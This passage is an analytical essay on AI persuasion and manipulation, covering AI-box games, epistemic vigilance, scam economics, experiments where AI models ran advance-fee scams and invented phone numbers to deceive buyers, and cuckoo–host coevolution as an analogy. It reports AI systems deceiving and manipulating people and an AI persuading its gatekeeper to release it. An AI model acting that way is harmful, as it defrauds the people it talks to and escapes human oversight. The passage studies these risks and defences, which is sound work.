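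Yudkowsky played the role of the AI in five games. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he won the first two, in 2002, and lost two of the later three, with stakes of up to $5,000.

The three Gatekeepers' losses are surprising. They suggest that a person using only text can sometimes persuade someone to do something that person had set out not to do, without tricking them about what they are agreeing to. The losses are evidence against the view that text is too limited a medium for this kind of persuasion.

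However, the games are weak evidence that AI could control nearly anyone. The five Gatekeepers chose to play, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, three releases in five games would be compatible with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players also keep the conversation secret by default, so outsiders can't check whether the winning argument would work outside a game. For instance, a Gatekeeper might give in because a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously.

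The games differ from the real situation in ways that could make persuasion either easier or harder. A real guard would have far more to lose by releasing a dangerous AI and could stop talking. But a real AI could offer real rewards, lie about what it was asking for, and keep trying for months. Controlled trials with published transcripts, randomly chosen participants and real penalties for giving in would be much more informative, within ethical limits.

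### Why people might be hard to persuade

Some people expect AI to master persuasion later than mathematics or programming. Our ancestors benefited from winning others over and from not being talked into disastrous choices, but not from skill at calculus, so natural selection may have left much less room for improvement in persuasion. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues are evidence against the prediction that AI would be slow to beat human persuaders. Machines can surpass abilities that natural selection improved, as cars did with covering long distances. The argument may apply better to resistance to persuasion, because even an AI that beats every human persuader still has to persuade a human.

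Sperber, Clément and colleagues give the best-known account of that resistance in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. Listeners benefit from true information, but speakers benefit from whatever has the effect they want, true or not. If listeners could not protect themselves, they would stop benefiting from communication. They infer that vigilance must have evolved together with the ability to communicate.

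They compare vigilance to walking through a crowd. You trust others not to bump into you, but you also track where they are going, usually without noticing, and pay more attention when someone looks careless or aggressive. This kind of vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and it makes ordinary trust possible.

Sperber and colleagues conclude that Daniel Gilbert's experiments, which seem to show that people believe things automatically, are weak evidence for gullibility. Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants made-up facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. But they had no reason to care whether these statements were true. When later experiments used statements whose falsity would matter, such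 as "Patrick is a good father", automatic belief disappeared.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier extends this account to argue that gullibility is not widespread. His article in the magazine Reason, *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, compares humans to omnivores, which try many foods and so must be careful about what they eat. Humans likewise accept far more kinds of information than other apes do, and check it more carefully. On this view, someone too tired or confused to check a message properly tends to become stubborn rather than gullible.

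Mercier's main historical example is the Korean War, when Communist captors tried to convert American prisoners using methods that included sleep deprivation. Of about 4,400 prisoners, 23 (roughly half a percent) chose to go to China. He thinks there were probably no real converts, since some prisoners had collaborated and feared courts-martial at home.

This is good evidence that exhaustion and force can't control minds, but much weaker evidence that a patient, knowledgeable chatbot can't manipulate people. Mercier says that interrogators do better when they build trust and engage suspects in discussion, and he told 80,000 Hours that good arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind. An AI persuader can use both methods. If people are open to good arguments and speakers they trust, a manipulator's best strategy is to imitate both.

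Critics also doubt that vigilance works as well as its defenders suggest. *Book Review*, on the website Traditions of Conflict, accepts that writers have exaggerated human gullibility, but does not accept that deception is therefore rare and unsuccessful. In *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer discusses a group of believers who shut out dissenters, and suggests that such people have switched from vigilance to recklessness.

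In *The Evolution of Testimony*, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian draws on research into deception detection and animal signaling to argue that what people tell one another is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, rather than because listeners are vigilant. If he is right, people have been safe partly because most of the people around them had little reason to lie. A manipulator who runs thousands of AI persuaders would remove that protection, and listeners might turn out to be worse at detecting lies than they had realized. Experiments can test this by varying how often a speaker lies and measuring whether listeners adjust.

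Text also lacks things that human persuaders rely on. Burtell and Woodside mention body language and first-hand experience, such as having eaten at a restaurant before recommending it. Cult leaders have used drugs and social pressure as well as words. These limits make total control through conversation alone less plausible, but AI can already generate voices, images and video, and it can recruit people to apply social pressure in person.

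People also tend to reject messages that conflict with their existing beliefs. Even when they accept a strange belief, they often don't act on it. Mercier notes that most people who accused Hillary Clinton's aides of abusing children in a pizzeria did no more than leave the restaurant one-star reviews. An AI that changes what people say they believe may therefore have little control over what they do.

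Mercier thinks beliefs usually follow behavior. People who already want to attack a minority, for example, look for a reason that makes the attack seem right. Even so, an AI could still supply convincing reasons to people who are already inclined to act. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* likewise warns that highly persuasive systems could intensify motivated reasoning, in which people look for grounds to believe what suits them.

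Experience also corrects some false beliefs. If an AI adviser keeps predicting rain on sunny days, its users will stop listening. This protects people best when errors show up quickly and before they do much harm. It protects them much less on moral and political questions, where errors may never become obvious, and in cases of fraud, where people discover the error after they have lost their money.

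People sometimes change deeply held views. Mercier gives the example of same-sex marriage, which many individuals in Western countries have come to support over several decades. He credits repeated conversations with friends, family and colleagues, and cites an experiment in which a 20-minute doorstep conversation about transgender rights had a small but detectable effect. He doubted that anyone could do this on a large scale, because people have so little time and attention. Chatbots make such conversations much easier to hold, at least with people who already want to talk to them. Whether people trust an AI as they would a friend is an empirical question, as is whether many conversations add up or each has less effect than the last.

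### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

Even very persuasive AI might change little if every side has it. Mercier argues that if AI makes misleading stories more engaging, journalists can use it to make accurate ones more engaging too. Since people see far more reliable news than fake news, he thinks a small improvement in reliable news would outweigh a much larger one in fake news.

Opposing arguments cancel out only if people hear both sides and the two sides are about equally strong. The 2025 paper *Sophistry on steroids?* argues that persuasive AI may instead let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political questions. Groups with more money and data could build better persuaders, win more supporters and collect more data from them. A more hopeful possibility is that a few groups dominate the new medium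 at first, but it becomes more competitive as others learn to use it. The outcome will depend heavily on who controls the AI systems most people use.

Rival AIs also may not help people find the truth. The LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that two AIs in a debate might not be in a position to catch each other's lies. They could also often mislead people without lying, by emphasizing some evidence and ignoring the rest. A rival could point out what was missing, but the listener would still have to judge which omissions mattered. Researchers can test whether rivals help by giving people two opposed AI persuaders and checking whether those people end up closer to the truth or just less sure of everything.

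The argument that rival persuaders will answer each other works best for elections and public debates, where opponents have a reason to do so. It works badly for fraud, because two scammers targeting the same person gain nothing by telling her to keep her money. She needs a bank, a relative or an AI warden to argue the other side.

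## Recruiting a few susceptible people, and how far redundancy protects

Mercier finds the Korean War reassuring because only 23 of about 4,400 American prisoners chose to go to China. But 23 would have been enough for a recruiter who needed 20. Some attackers can ignore typical people and rely on tail persuadability, the existence of a few people who are far easier to persuade than average.

If 1 approach in 10,000 succeeds, an attacker who approaches a million people gets 100 recruits on average. A defense that halves the success rate leaves 50. The rate has to fall more than a hundredfold, to below 1 in a million, before the attacker can expect fewer than one recruit. Even at exactly 1 in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one person says yes. To cut that chance to 5%, the rate has to fall to about 1 in 20 million.

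How much the halving helps depends on what the attacker wants. If a thief takes $500 from each victim, cutting the number of victims from 100 to 50 halves the total loss. But if a spy needs only one person to plant a listening device, the halving doesn't help, because any one of the remaining 50 recruits is enough.

An average also may not show whom a defense protects. If a warning worked on everyone who already had doubts, but not on the 30 most trusting of those 100 recruits, a trial would measure a 70% reduction in successes. That is an excellent result, but the spy would still have 30 people to choose from.

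### Why scammers screen for gullibility

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains how the effort of finding susceptible people affects what scammers write. Herley found that 51% of the emails on a website that catalogs scams named Nigeria as the source of a promised fortune, and another 34% named some other West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with this scam, and scammers who invent the rest of the story could easily name a different country.

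Herley argues that the absurdity saves the scammer time. Sending the email takes almost no work, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. Most people who answered a believable email would become suspicious before paying, wasting the scammer's effort. An absurd email puts those people off at the start. Herley expects that a more believable one would attract more replies and more people who would eventually pay, but would earn less overall.

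In Herley's model, a target is viable if attacking that person yields money. A fraction d of the population is viable. Each viable target brings a net gain G, and each attack on anyone else costs C. Attacking everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, the gain from a success therefore has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

When attacking everyone would lose money, the scammer has to choose. He can't see who is viable, but he has clues, such as where people live or whether they answered an absurd email. He combines the clues into a score and attacks everyone above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches a larger share of the viable targets (tp, for true positives) but also a larger share of everyone else (fp, for false positives). With N people in the population, his expected profit is

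N × [d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C]

A manipulator does best by lowering the cutoff for choosing targets until the next few wasted conversations would cost as much as the next few victims would bring in.

In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the score the scammer uses to pick targets ranks a random viable target above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of people are viable, the scammer attacks 82% of the viable targets. If only 1% are viable, he attacks 34% of them. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore cuts the number of victims 24-fold. Many gullible people escape because finding them would cost the scammer too much, not because of their own judgment.

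The flyingpenguin blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* objects that victims are often confident people caught through a particular bias, and that Herley's argument is a tautology. The first objection is a fair warning against treating gullibility as a fixed trait, but Herley's model requires only that some people are more likely to pay than others and that their replies help reveal which ones.

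### What cheap conversation changes

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) noted that most scams at the time began with an automated message and switched to a human once the victim answered. If a language model could handle the next few exchanges too, it might identify gullible respondents and make scams cheaper.

This lowers C in Herley's model. The table applies his example's scoring to a million people, of whom 100 are viable and would each bring in $1,000.

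| Cost of a failed conversation | People pursued in vain | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | about 290 | 5 |
| $1 | about 15,000 | 36 |
| $0.10 | about 180,000 | 82 |

The number of victims rises about sixteenfold because the scammer can afford to look for almost everyone who would pay, even though the public is no more gullible and he is no more persuasive. He also needs less money to get started. Herley calculates that a scammer who averages one victim per thousand attempts has a 37% chance of finding none in the first thousand. Those attempts would put him $20,000 in debt at $20 each, but only $20 at two cents each.

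Short scams may already be cheap to automate. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) told ten AI models to play someone who gives away patio furniture online and charges $70 in advance for delivery. The instructions never used the word "scam", and eight of the ten models played along in almost every conversation. AI models also played the buyers, who paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment, and less than half a cent with four of the models. These costs probably carry over to real scams much better than the success rates, since Squire wrote the buyers to be persuadable.

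Longer scams need far more conversation. In romance-baiting, a scammer poses as a friend or romantic partner for weeks or months, then steers the victim toward a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, most of whom criminal gangs had trafficked and forced to take part. At one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

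These workers screened people much as Herley's model predicts. They asked new contacts about their jobs, families and investment experience, and dropped those who had little money, rarely answered or kept expressing doubts.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an AI that ran a whole relationship. The main obstacle was that forced labor still cost less than automated access from an AI company. Squire's 2.5 cents doesn't contradict this, since a typical payment in that experiment came by the third turn. But AI prices are falling, and police raids are a greater threat to compounds full of workers than to software.

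Gressel and colleagues compared AI with human operators by having 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, chat with two partners on WhatsApp for a week. They chatted with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI that added typing errors and delays to its messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI got 46% of the volunteers to install it, and the humans got 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

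The gap is large, but it is a difference between roughly ten people and four. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, which might explain part of the difference. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, so the experiment skipped the early stage at which many targets drop out. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

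The study is still decent evidence that AI can build trust at least as well as a briefly trained person, which is enough for a scammer to replace expensive conversations with cheaper ones. But with only 22 volunteers, it can't show how many people in 10,000 would go on to lose money.

Herley suggested adding decoys, fake victims who waste a scammer's time. Scammers do seem to care about wasted time. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes Nigerian scammers who use the code word "alaye" to recognize one another, so that they don't waste time on fellow fraudsters. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates an AI system that posed as a victim to real scammers for five months. But if the scammer is also an AI, a wasted conversation may cost it only a cent or two. Decoys would then be more useful for collecting information, such as the bank accounts scammers want money sent to.

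### How unevenly susceptibility is spread

Some of the best evidence on political persuasion seems to suggest that few people are unusually susceptible. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that information moves people on both sides of politics in the same direction and by roughly similar amounts. His 2019 draft of the book puts the typical effect of a message such as an opinion article or video advertisement at about 5 percentage points. In one experiment, an article by Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat tax moved Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts, between half a point and a full point on a seven-point scale. This held for both people doing paid online tasks and policy professionals.

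Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 campaign advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The effects were small regardless of who sent the message or who saw it.

This is strong evidence against the idea that some large, easily identified group is gullible about politics, but hardly any evidence against the existence of rare individuals who are. An experiment compares the average opinion of people who saw a message with the average of people who didn't, and never observes the same person both with and without the message. If 1 person in 10,000 moved by the full 100 points, the average would rise by 0.01 points, far too little to detect. The 34,000 participants would include only three or four such people. Comparisons of subgroups in experiments with AI persuaders have the same limitation.

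In *Conversation Among Critics*, by Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), the political scientist Jamie Druckman notes that the book does not explore differences in people's ability and motivation, or messages aimed at particular people. He also asks whether effects would be as uniform if the dose varied. A month of daily conversation is a much larger dose than one article.

Harms concentrated among a few people might reveal the tail of susceptibility more directly. Herley remarks that people who have fallen for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a second one that promises to recover their money, but he gives no data. Even good data on repeat victims would be hard to interpret, because scammers have good reason to return to someone who has already paid.

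Chatbot users who develop delusions may be another sign that a few people are unusually susceptible. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

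These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. People also develop psychosis without chatbots, and OpenAI gives no comparison with similar people who don't use one. The measurement is also uncertain because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If the true rate were 2 in 10,000 and the detector wrongly flagged another 5 in 10,000, the estimate would still be 0.07%. Missed cases would make the estimate too low.

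The figures are more useful as evidence about access. Many people who may be in a vulnerable state already talk to a chatbot every week, and its developer has software that can pick out likely cases. Herley thought scammers could rarely build an accurate detector for very rare victims, because training one takes many examples. A company with hundreds of millions of users has far more examples. OpenAI uses its detector to protect people, but a malicious operator could use a similar one to find targets.

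A company that controls the chatbot can also apply a defense to all of its most susceptible users at once. OpenAI estimates that a model update cut responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental health conversations. Users didn't have to recognize that they were vulnerable or install anything. About a third of the bad responses remained, though, and the people receiving them may be the least able to judge them.

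Susceptibility may also come and go. Suppose everyone resists manipulation equally well except on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, perhaps after a bereavement. A persuader who approached a million people on any given day would still find about 100 who were susceptible. Comparisons between groups would not reveal this, because no group would be more gullible than another. If susceptibility works like this, Coppock's parallel effects are compatible with a few people being dangerously susceptible at any given time, and a persuader who talks to someone every day has a good chance of reaching them when they are.

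### Reports, and the need for the right person

A search through a million people is easy to notice, and some of those people will report it. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 reports the approach, and a messaging company closes an account after five reports. The account would reach about 5,000 people before it was closed. If 1 approach in 10,000 succeeds, that account would gain an average of 0.5 recruits, compared with 100 from a million approaches.

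The attacker can respond by opening 200 accounts, which brings the expected number of recruits back to 100. Reports are therefore a strong defense only if accounts are expensive or the company can tell which ones belong together. Matching the wording of messages may not be enough to link them. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams, found that more than 95% of the scams in its dataset resembled one another in meaning but not in sentence structure. It predicts that automated detection will become harder still as scammers use language models to customize their messages.

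Slow scams are even harder to report, because victims have nothing to complain about for weeks. Gressel and colleagues tested three companies' content filters on 250 AI-written dialogues that imitated the trust-building stages of romance-baiting. None of the filters correctly detected any of these dialogues, though one, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams. The filters flagged a few romance-baiting dialogues only because they misclassified harmless remarks as something else, such as harassment.

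Wider searches are more likely to be reported. In the example with 100 viable targets, the scammer who spends ten cents per conversation talks to about 180,000 people who never pay, and many of them will realize he was trying to scam them.

An attacker may also need someone with particular access, which most gullible people don't have. Herley gives the example of a theft that works only if the victim has money, has a certain flaw in her software, banks on the affected computer and has an account from which money can be moved irreversibly. Each condition reduces the number of suitable victims. If 1 person in 10,000 is persuadable and, independently, 1 in 10,000 can do what the attacker needs, only 1 in 100 million meets both conditions, so a million random approaches would almost certainly fail.

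A sensible attacker would start with the people who have access. Suppose 50 employees can copy a company's customer records. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in, the risk that at least one of them gives in would be 0.5%. But with 50 targets, the attacker can spend months studying each one. If that raises each person's chance to 1%, the overall risk is 39%. Training that halves each person's chance lowers it to 22%. A defense that works on average is much more valuable here than against a search through a million people, and training 50 people is affordable.

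Differences between people also make an attacker's search harder. In another calculation, Herley divides the viable targets into 20 equal groups and assumes that each group falls only for its own kind of attack. The share of viable targets that a scammer can profitably attack then drops from 34% to 2%. This protection is likely to weaken as AI improves, because one system can hold a different conversation with each person and switch approach when the first one fails, so it may be able to target all 20 groups together.

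### Redundancy and correlated failure

An institution can also set up its decisions so that manipulating one susceptible person isn't enough. Suppose a company requires three people to approve a large payment, and a manipulator has a 10% chance of persuading each of them. If the three decide independently, the chance of persuading them all is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The manipulator is a hundred times less likely to succeed than with one approver, although each person is as easy to fool as before.

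Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a single cause sways all three, such as a forged contract that each of them reads. The chance of failure becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. That is roughly 50 times higher than the independent figure. Engineers call this correlated failure, and adding more approvers does little to prevent it:

| Approvers | Fully independent | With a 5% chance of a shared cause |
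|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Better individual judgment also helps little. If training halves each approver's chance of being fooled to 5%, the chance that all three are fooled only falls from 5.1% to 5.0%. Halving the chance of a shared cause brings it down to 2.6%. So the company gains most by making the checks different from one another. One approver could call the supplier on a known number, another could compare the bank details with earlier invoices, and a third could decide without seeing any of the manipulator's messages. Shared causes are easy to overlook. For example, three careful people may all have asked the same AI assistant to summarize the contract, or two may have trusted the first.

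Replacing the approvers with three copies of an AI model would make this worse. Squire's guarded buyers refused to pay strangers, but an invented phone number could persuade them. When the AI model Kimi K3 played both seller and guarded buyer, the seller invented a number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid all 16 times. DeepSeek's model did the same in 8 out of 8. The buyers paid partly because Squire had instructed them to accept a phone number as reassurance, but three AI approvers with identical instructions would share a weakness in the same way. Different models with different instructions should do better, as long as they don't all fall for the same tricks.

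Redundancy also depends on who picks the approvers. Suppose any three of 50 managers can authorize the payment, and each has a 10% chance of being persuadable. On average, five are persuadable, and there is an 89% chance that at least three are. A manipulator who can try all 50 will probably succeed. If the three approvers are chosen at random instead, the risk falls back to 0.1%. Trying all 50 is dangerous for the manipulator, however, because about 45 will refuse and any of them could raise the alarm.

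Individuals rarely have this kind of protection. When a scammer talks someone into a bank transfer, that person usually approves it alone, unless the bank or a relative steps in.

A persistent manipulator can get past even independent approvers. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three, a manipulator who can make 1,000 separate attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company can prevent this by freezing the request and warning the other approvers after the first refusal.

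## How deception and detection evolve together in nature

A company that freezes a payment whenever one approver refuses will also hold up some honest suppliers. Birds face a similar trade-off when they guard their nests against cuckoos. Cuckoos are brood parasites, meaning they lay their eggs in the nests of other species (their hosts), which then raise the chicks. Biologists can put model eggs into real nests and count how many the hosts throw out, so they have measured both how often the deception works and what the hosts lose by resisting it.

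### From copied eggs to copied chicks

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the common cuckoo exploits reed warblers. The female visits the nest in the late afternoon while the warblers are still laying, removes one egg, lays her own in its place and leaves within ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and pushes the warblers' eggs out of the nest. The warblers then feed it for about five weeks as it grows to six times their weight.

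Davies and Michael Brooke used model eggs to find out why the cuckoo lays the way she does. The warblers rejected poor copies of their own eggs more often than good ones. They threw out even good copies that appeared before they had started laying, and were more likely to reject a good copy at dawn, when they are usually at the nest, than in the afternoon. The cuckoo's timing and the look of her egg help her avoid rejection.

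The hosts' defenses also seem to have evolved in response to cuckoos. Birds that cuckoos can't use as hosts, such as species that nest in holes, rarely reject odd eggs, while most of the cuckoo's main hosts in Europe do reject them. The dunnock is an exception because it accepts eggs that look nothing like its own, and the cuckoos that specialize in dunnocks lay speckled brown eggs among its plain blue ones. Cuckoos seem to evolve eggs that closely match a host's only when that host rejects odd eggs.

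Each species evolves in response to the other, a process called coevolution. In a few hosts, this has extended from eggs to chicks. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, found that when cuckoos get past a host's egg defenses, the next stage is for the host to reject chicks. Australia's superb fairy-wrens do this. The cuckoos have responded with chicks that mimic fairy-wren chicks, according to Langmore (2010) in *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens*.

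Davies reports a possible reason why most hosts of the common cuckoo never reject chicks. Birds learn what their eggs look like from the ones in their nest. If they learned to recognize chicks the same way, a pair whose first nest contained only a cuckoo chick would reject all their own young afterwards, and hosts would lose more young that way than by accepting every chick.

A cuckoo chick gets fed without looking like a warbler chick because its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood. In one experiment, reed warblers fed a lone blackbird chick less than a cuckoo chick of the same weight. When researchers played cuckoo calls next to the blackbird, the warblers fed it just as much as the cuckoo. A cuckoo's egg deceives by imitating the warbler's own eggs, while the call works more like flattery or false urgency, because it triggers a response that is usually useful to the warbler.

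### The cost of false alarms

A warbler that tries to remove a well-copied cuckoo egg may throw out its own by mistake. Davies calculates when the attempt is worthwhile. A pair that accepts every egg keeps four eggs if no cuckoo comes and loses them all if one does. A pair that tries to reject picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. If a cuckoo has visited, a correct choice saves 2.5 eggs on average, because the pair often cracks one of its own while removing the cuckoo's. Since the pair chooses correctly 70% of the time, it saves an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. If no cuckoo has visited, mistakes reduce the average from 4 eggs to 3.6.

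Rejecting therefore gains 1.75 eggs when there is a cuckoo egg and loses 0.4 when there isn't. It pays if the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, p, satisfies

p > 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.75) ≈ 19%

Herley's condition for when a scammer should attack everyone has the same form, with viable targets in place of cuckoo eggs.

| Share of nests with a cuckoo egg | Eggs kept by accepting | Eggs kept by rejecting |
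|---|---|---|
| 6% (average for Britain) | 3.76 | 3.49 |
| 9% (study site, 1986) | 3.64 | 3.43 |
| 22% (study site, 1985) | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 2.00 | 2.68 |

At the average rate of cuckoo parasitism in Britain, warblers that accept every cuckoo egg that looks like their own do better than warblers that try to reject such eggs. This fits the finding that warblers accepted 97% of model eggs that closely resembled their own. A victim that is often fooled may therefore have the best defense available to it.

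Warblers also adjust their defenses when the risk changes. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, followed one population in Cambridgeshire as the share of nests parasitized by cuckoos fell from 24% in 1985 to 1% in 2012. The warblers rejected 31 of 42 poorly copied eggs (74%) in 1985 and 1986, 32 of 126 (25%) in 1997, and 11 of 59 (19%) in 2012. The paper's abstract gives a fall from 61% to 11%, but the trend is the same. Davies considers the early decline in rejection too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably changing their behavior. If cuckoos came back suddenly, the warblers would presumably be easy to fool at first.

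How warblers recognize that the risk has risen is less clear. In 1985 and 1986, warblers normally rejected 1 of 25 good copies of their own eggs, but rejected 9 of 23 after seeing a stuffed cuckoo at the nest. However, *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo*, which used video of 70 great reed warbler nests, found that hosts were no more likely to reject a cuckoo's egg after seeing the cuckoo. The studies differed in both the species and the warning the birds received. A stuffed cuckoo stays for minutes, while a real one leaves within seconds and sometimes visits without laying.

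Hosts can also evolve eggs that are harder to copy. The African cuckoo finch parasitizes the tawny-flanked prinia. Each female prinia lays eggs with a distinct color and pattern, so no single cuckoo finch egg can match them all. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (2011) compared the prinia with the red-faced cisticola, another host. The prinia had more varied eggs but was worse at telling eggs apart. On average, the two species were equally good at rejecting the cuckoo finch eggs that mimicked their own.

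Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* that prinias accept 35% of cuckoo finch eggs, while zitting cisticolas accept only 15%. Zitting cisticola eggs come in six distinct types, such as blue with dark speckles. In experiments with eggs from other zitting cisticola nests, the birds rejected 51 of the 52 that differed in type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched. They threw out one of their own eggs in only 1 of 90 experiments. A statistical model predicts a higher rate of such mistakes, about 11%, which is still the lowest among the four species studied.

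Stricter checking normally catches more fakes but also raises more false alarms. The zitting cisticola accepts fewer fakes and also rejects fewer of its own eggs, because its eggs are easy to tell from most others. A family's secret code word works similarly, since nobody has to judge whether a voice on the phone sounds right. The word has to be secret because an AI can write a different message for each person, whereas a cuckoo finch can't change its egg to suit the nest. For the same reason, variety alone will protect people less than it protects prinias.

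### Why hosts fall behind

Some hosts may not have had time to adapt, which biologists call evolutionary lag. The best evidence comes from the brown-headed cowbird, a brood parasite that spread through North America over the past two centuries as people cleared forests. Davies cites a comparison in which grassland and scrub species, the cowbird's old hosts, rejected its eggs more than forest species that had encountered it only recently. Among the old hosts, but not the new ones, species that lost more to cowbirds also rejected their eggs more.

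One side can also evolve more slowly because it has less at stake. Dawkins and Krebs (1979) called this the life-dinner principle in *Arms races between and within species*. A rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner, so natural selection should improve rabbits faster. With cuckoos, the deceiver has more at stake, because a cuckoo that never fools a host leaves no young, while a warbler that loses one brood can often breed again.

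How often the two sides meet also matters. Even a deadly enemy puts little pressure on its victims to evolve defenses if most of them never encounter it, which is the rare-enemy effect. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both ideas into one model. Selection is stronger on prey than on predators only if

b < (ap)² × (predators / prey) × (m_predator / m_prey)

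Here b measures how much failed hunts shorten a predator's life, a is how often each predator attacks, p is the share of attacks that succeed, and the two m terms are death rates from other causes. If a is 1, half of attacks succeed and the two death rates are equal, b has to be below 0.025 with ten prey per predator, and below 0.0025 with a hundred. Since prey usually outnumber predators, the rare-enemy effect can easily outweigh the life-dinner principle.

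McLean and colleagues also modeled how running speeds evolve. Once one side was far ahead, selection weakened on both, because a very slow rabbit that becomes slightly faster still gets caught. Predators sometimes evolved to succeed almost every time, but prey never became almost completely safe, because predators that nearly always fail are under strong pressure to improve. The model leaves out the drawbacks of being fast, so real contests may be less extreme.

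### What keeps signals honest

Animals can trust a signal when a liar would lose more than it gains by sending it. Biologists call this costly signaling. Suppose a display makes rivals back off, which gains any animal 5 units of food. A strong animal loses 2 units by displaying, and a weak one loses 8. Only strong animals will display, so rivals can rely on the signal. If weak animals' loss drops to 4 units, they will display too, and rivals can no longer tell from the display which animals are strong.

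Some human signs of sincerity work the same way. Patient attention is evidence of good intentions only while it takes a con artist more effort than the theft is worth, so it becomes weaker evidence once AI can provide it with little effort.

Mimicry can also stop working when mimics become too common. Many harmless flies look like wasps, and birds that have been stung avoid both. If a bird gains 1 unit by eating a fly and loses 4 by attacking a wasp, avoiding both is best until flies make up more than 80% of the insects with wasp-like markings. Beyond that point, the bird does better by attacking, and the markings no longer protect the flies or the wasps.

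This limit works because the bird quickly learns what it has caught. A warbler that raises a cuckoo may never find out that the chick isn't its own. Fraud is more like the fly's deception, since victims usually discover their loss eventually, and widespread fraud makes people suspicious. Political manipulation may be more like the cuckoo's, because a person can hold a false belief for life without learning where it came from.

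### How the contests turn out

Outcomes vary among host species. Davies compiled tests of how hosts treat eggs that look unlike their own. Of 58 species that cuckoos use as hosts, 26 rejected more than three quarters of the eggs, 15 rejected less than a quarter, and 17 were in between. Of 51 species that cowbirds use, 19 were strong rejecters, 27 mostly accepted the eggs, and only 5 were in between.

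When a host resists successfully, the parasite may switch to another. Common cuckoos in Japan, for example, began laying their eggs in the nests of azure-winged magpies. This resembles displacement in fraud. Resistance can also protect other hosts. In a model Davies describes, the hosts that suffer most evolve to reject cowbird eggs, and the cowbird population then shrinks, which reduces the risk to the other hosts. Human defenses will protect other people in this way only if failure makes manipulators quit, and cheap AI makes it easier for them to keep going after they fail.

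Some hosts tolerate parasites instead of resisting them. Australia's splendid fairywrens have a breeding season of about five months, so a pair that raises a cuckoo still has time to raise its own young. Medina (2017) discusses the idea that hosts evolve to lay several small clutches, so that each cuckoo destroys fewer eggs. Keeping little money in the account used for everyday payments similarly reduces the damage from a successful attack.

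Some arms races keep escalating, as the one between fairy-wrens and bronze-cuckoos did when it moved from eggs to chicks. An arms race can also stabilize. In a model by Takasu (2003), the parasite's eggs at first evolve to follow changes in the host's eggs, and then both species settle into a fixed set of egg types.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Sperber and colleagues argue that human vigilance evolved alongside communication, but people and institutions can also adapt without natural selection. We can therefore infer little from evolutionary lag in birds about how long a society will take to adapt.

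AI persuaders also improve differently from cuckoos. Cuckoos get better at fooling hosts because the ones that succeed leave more young. Developers train AI models, often for general usefulness, so a model can become more persuasive before it is exposed to any of the defenses people use. Its improvement may therefore come in larger jumps. Developers can also retrain or withdraw a model that manipulates people, and nothing similar happens to cuckoos. A scammer who keeps the AI-written messages that earn the most is using a process closer to natural selection, but he can test a new batch every day.

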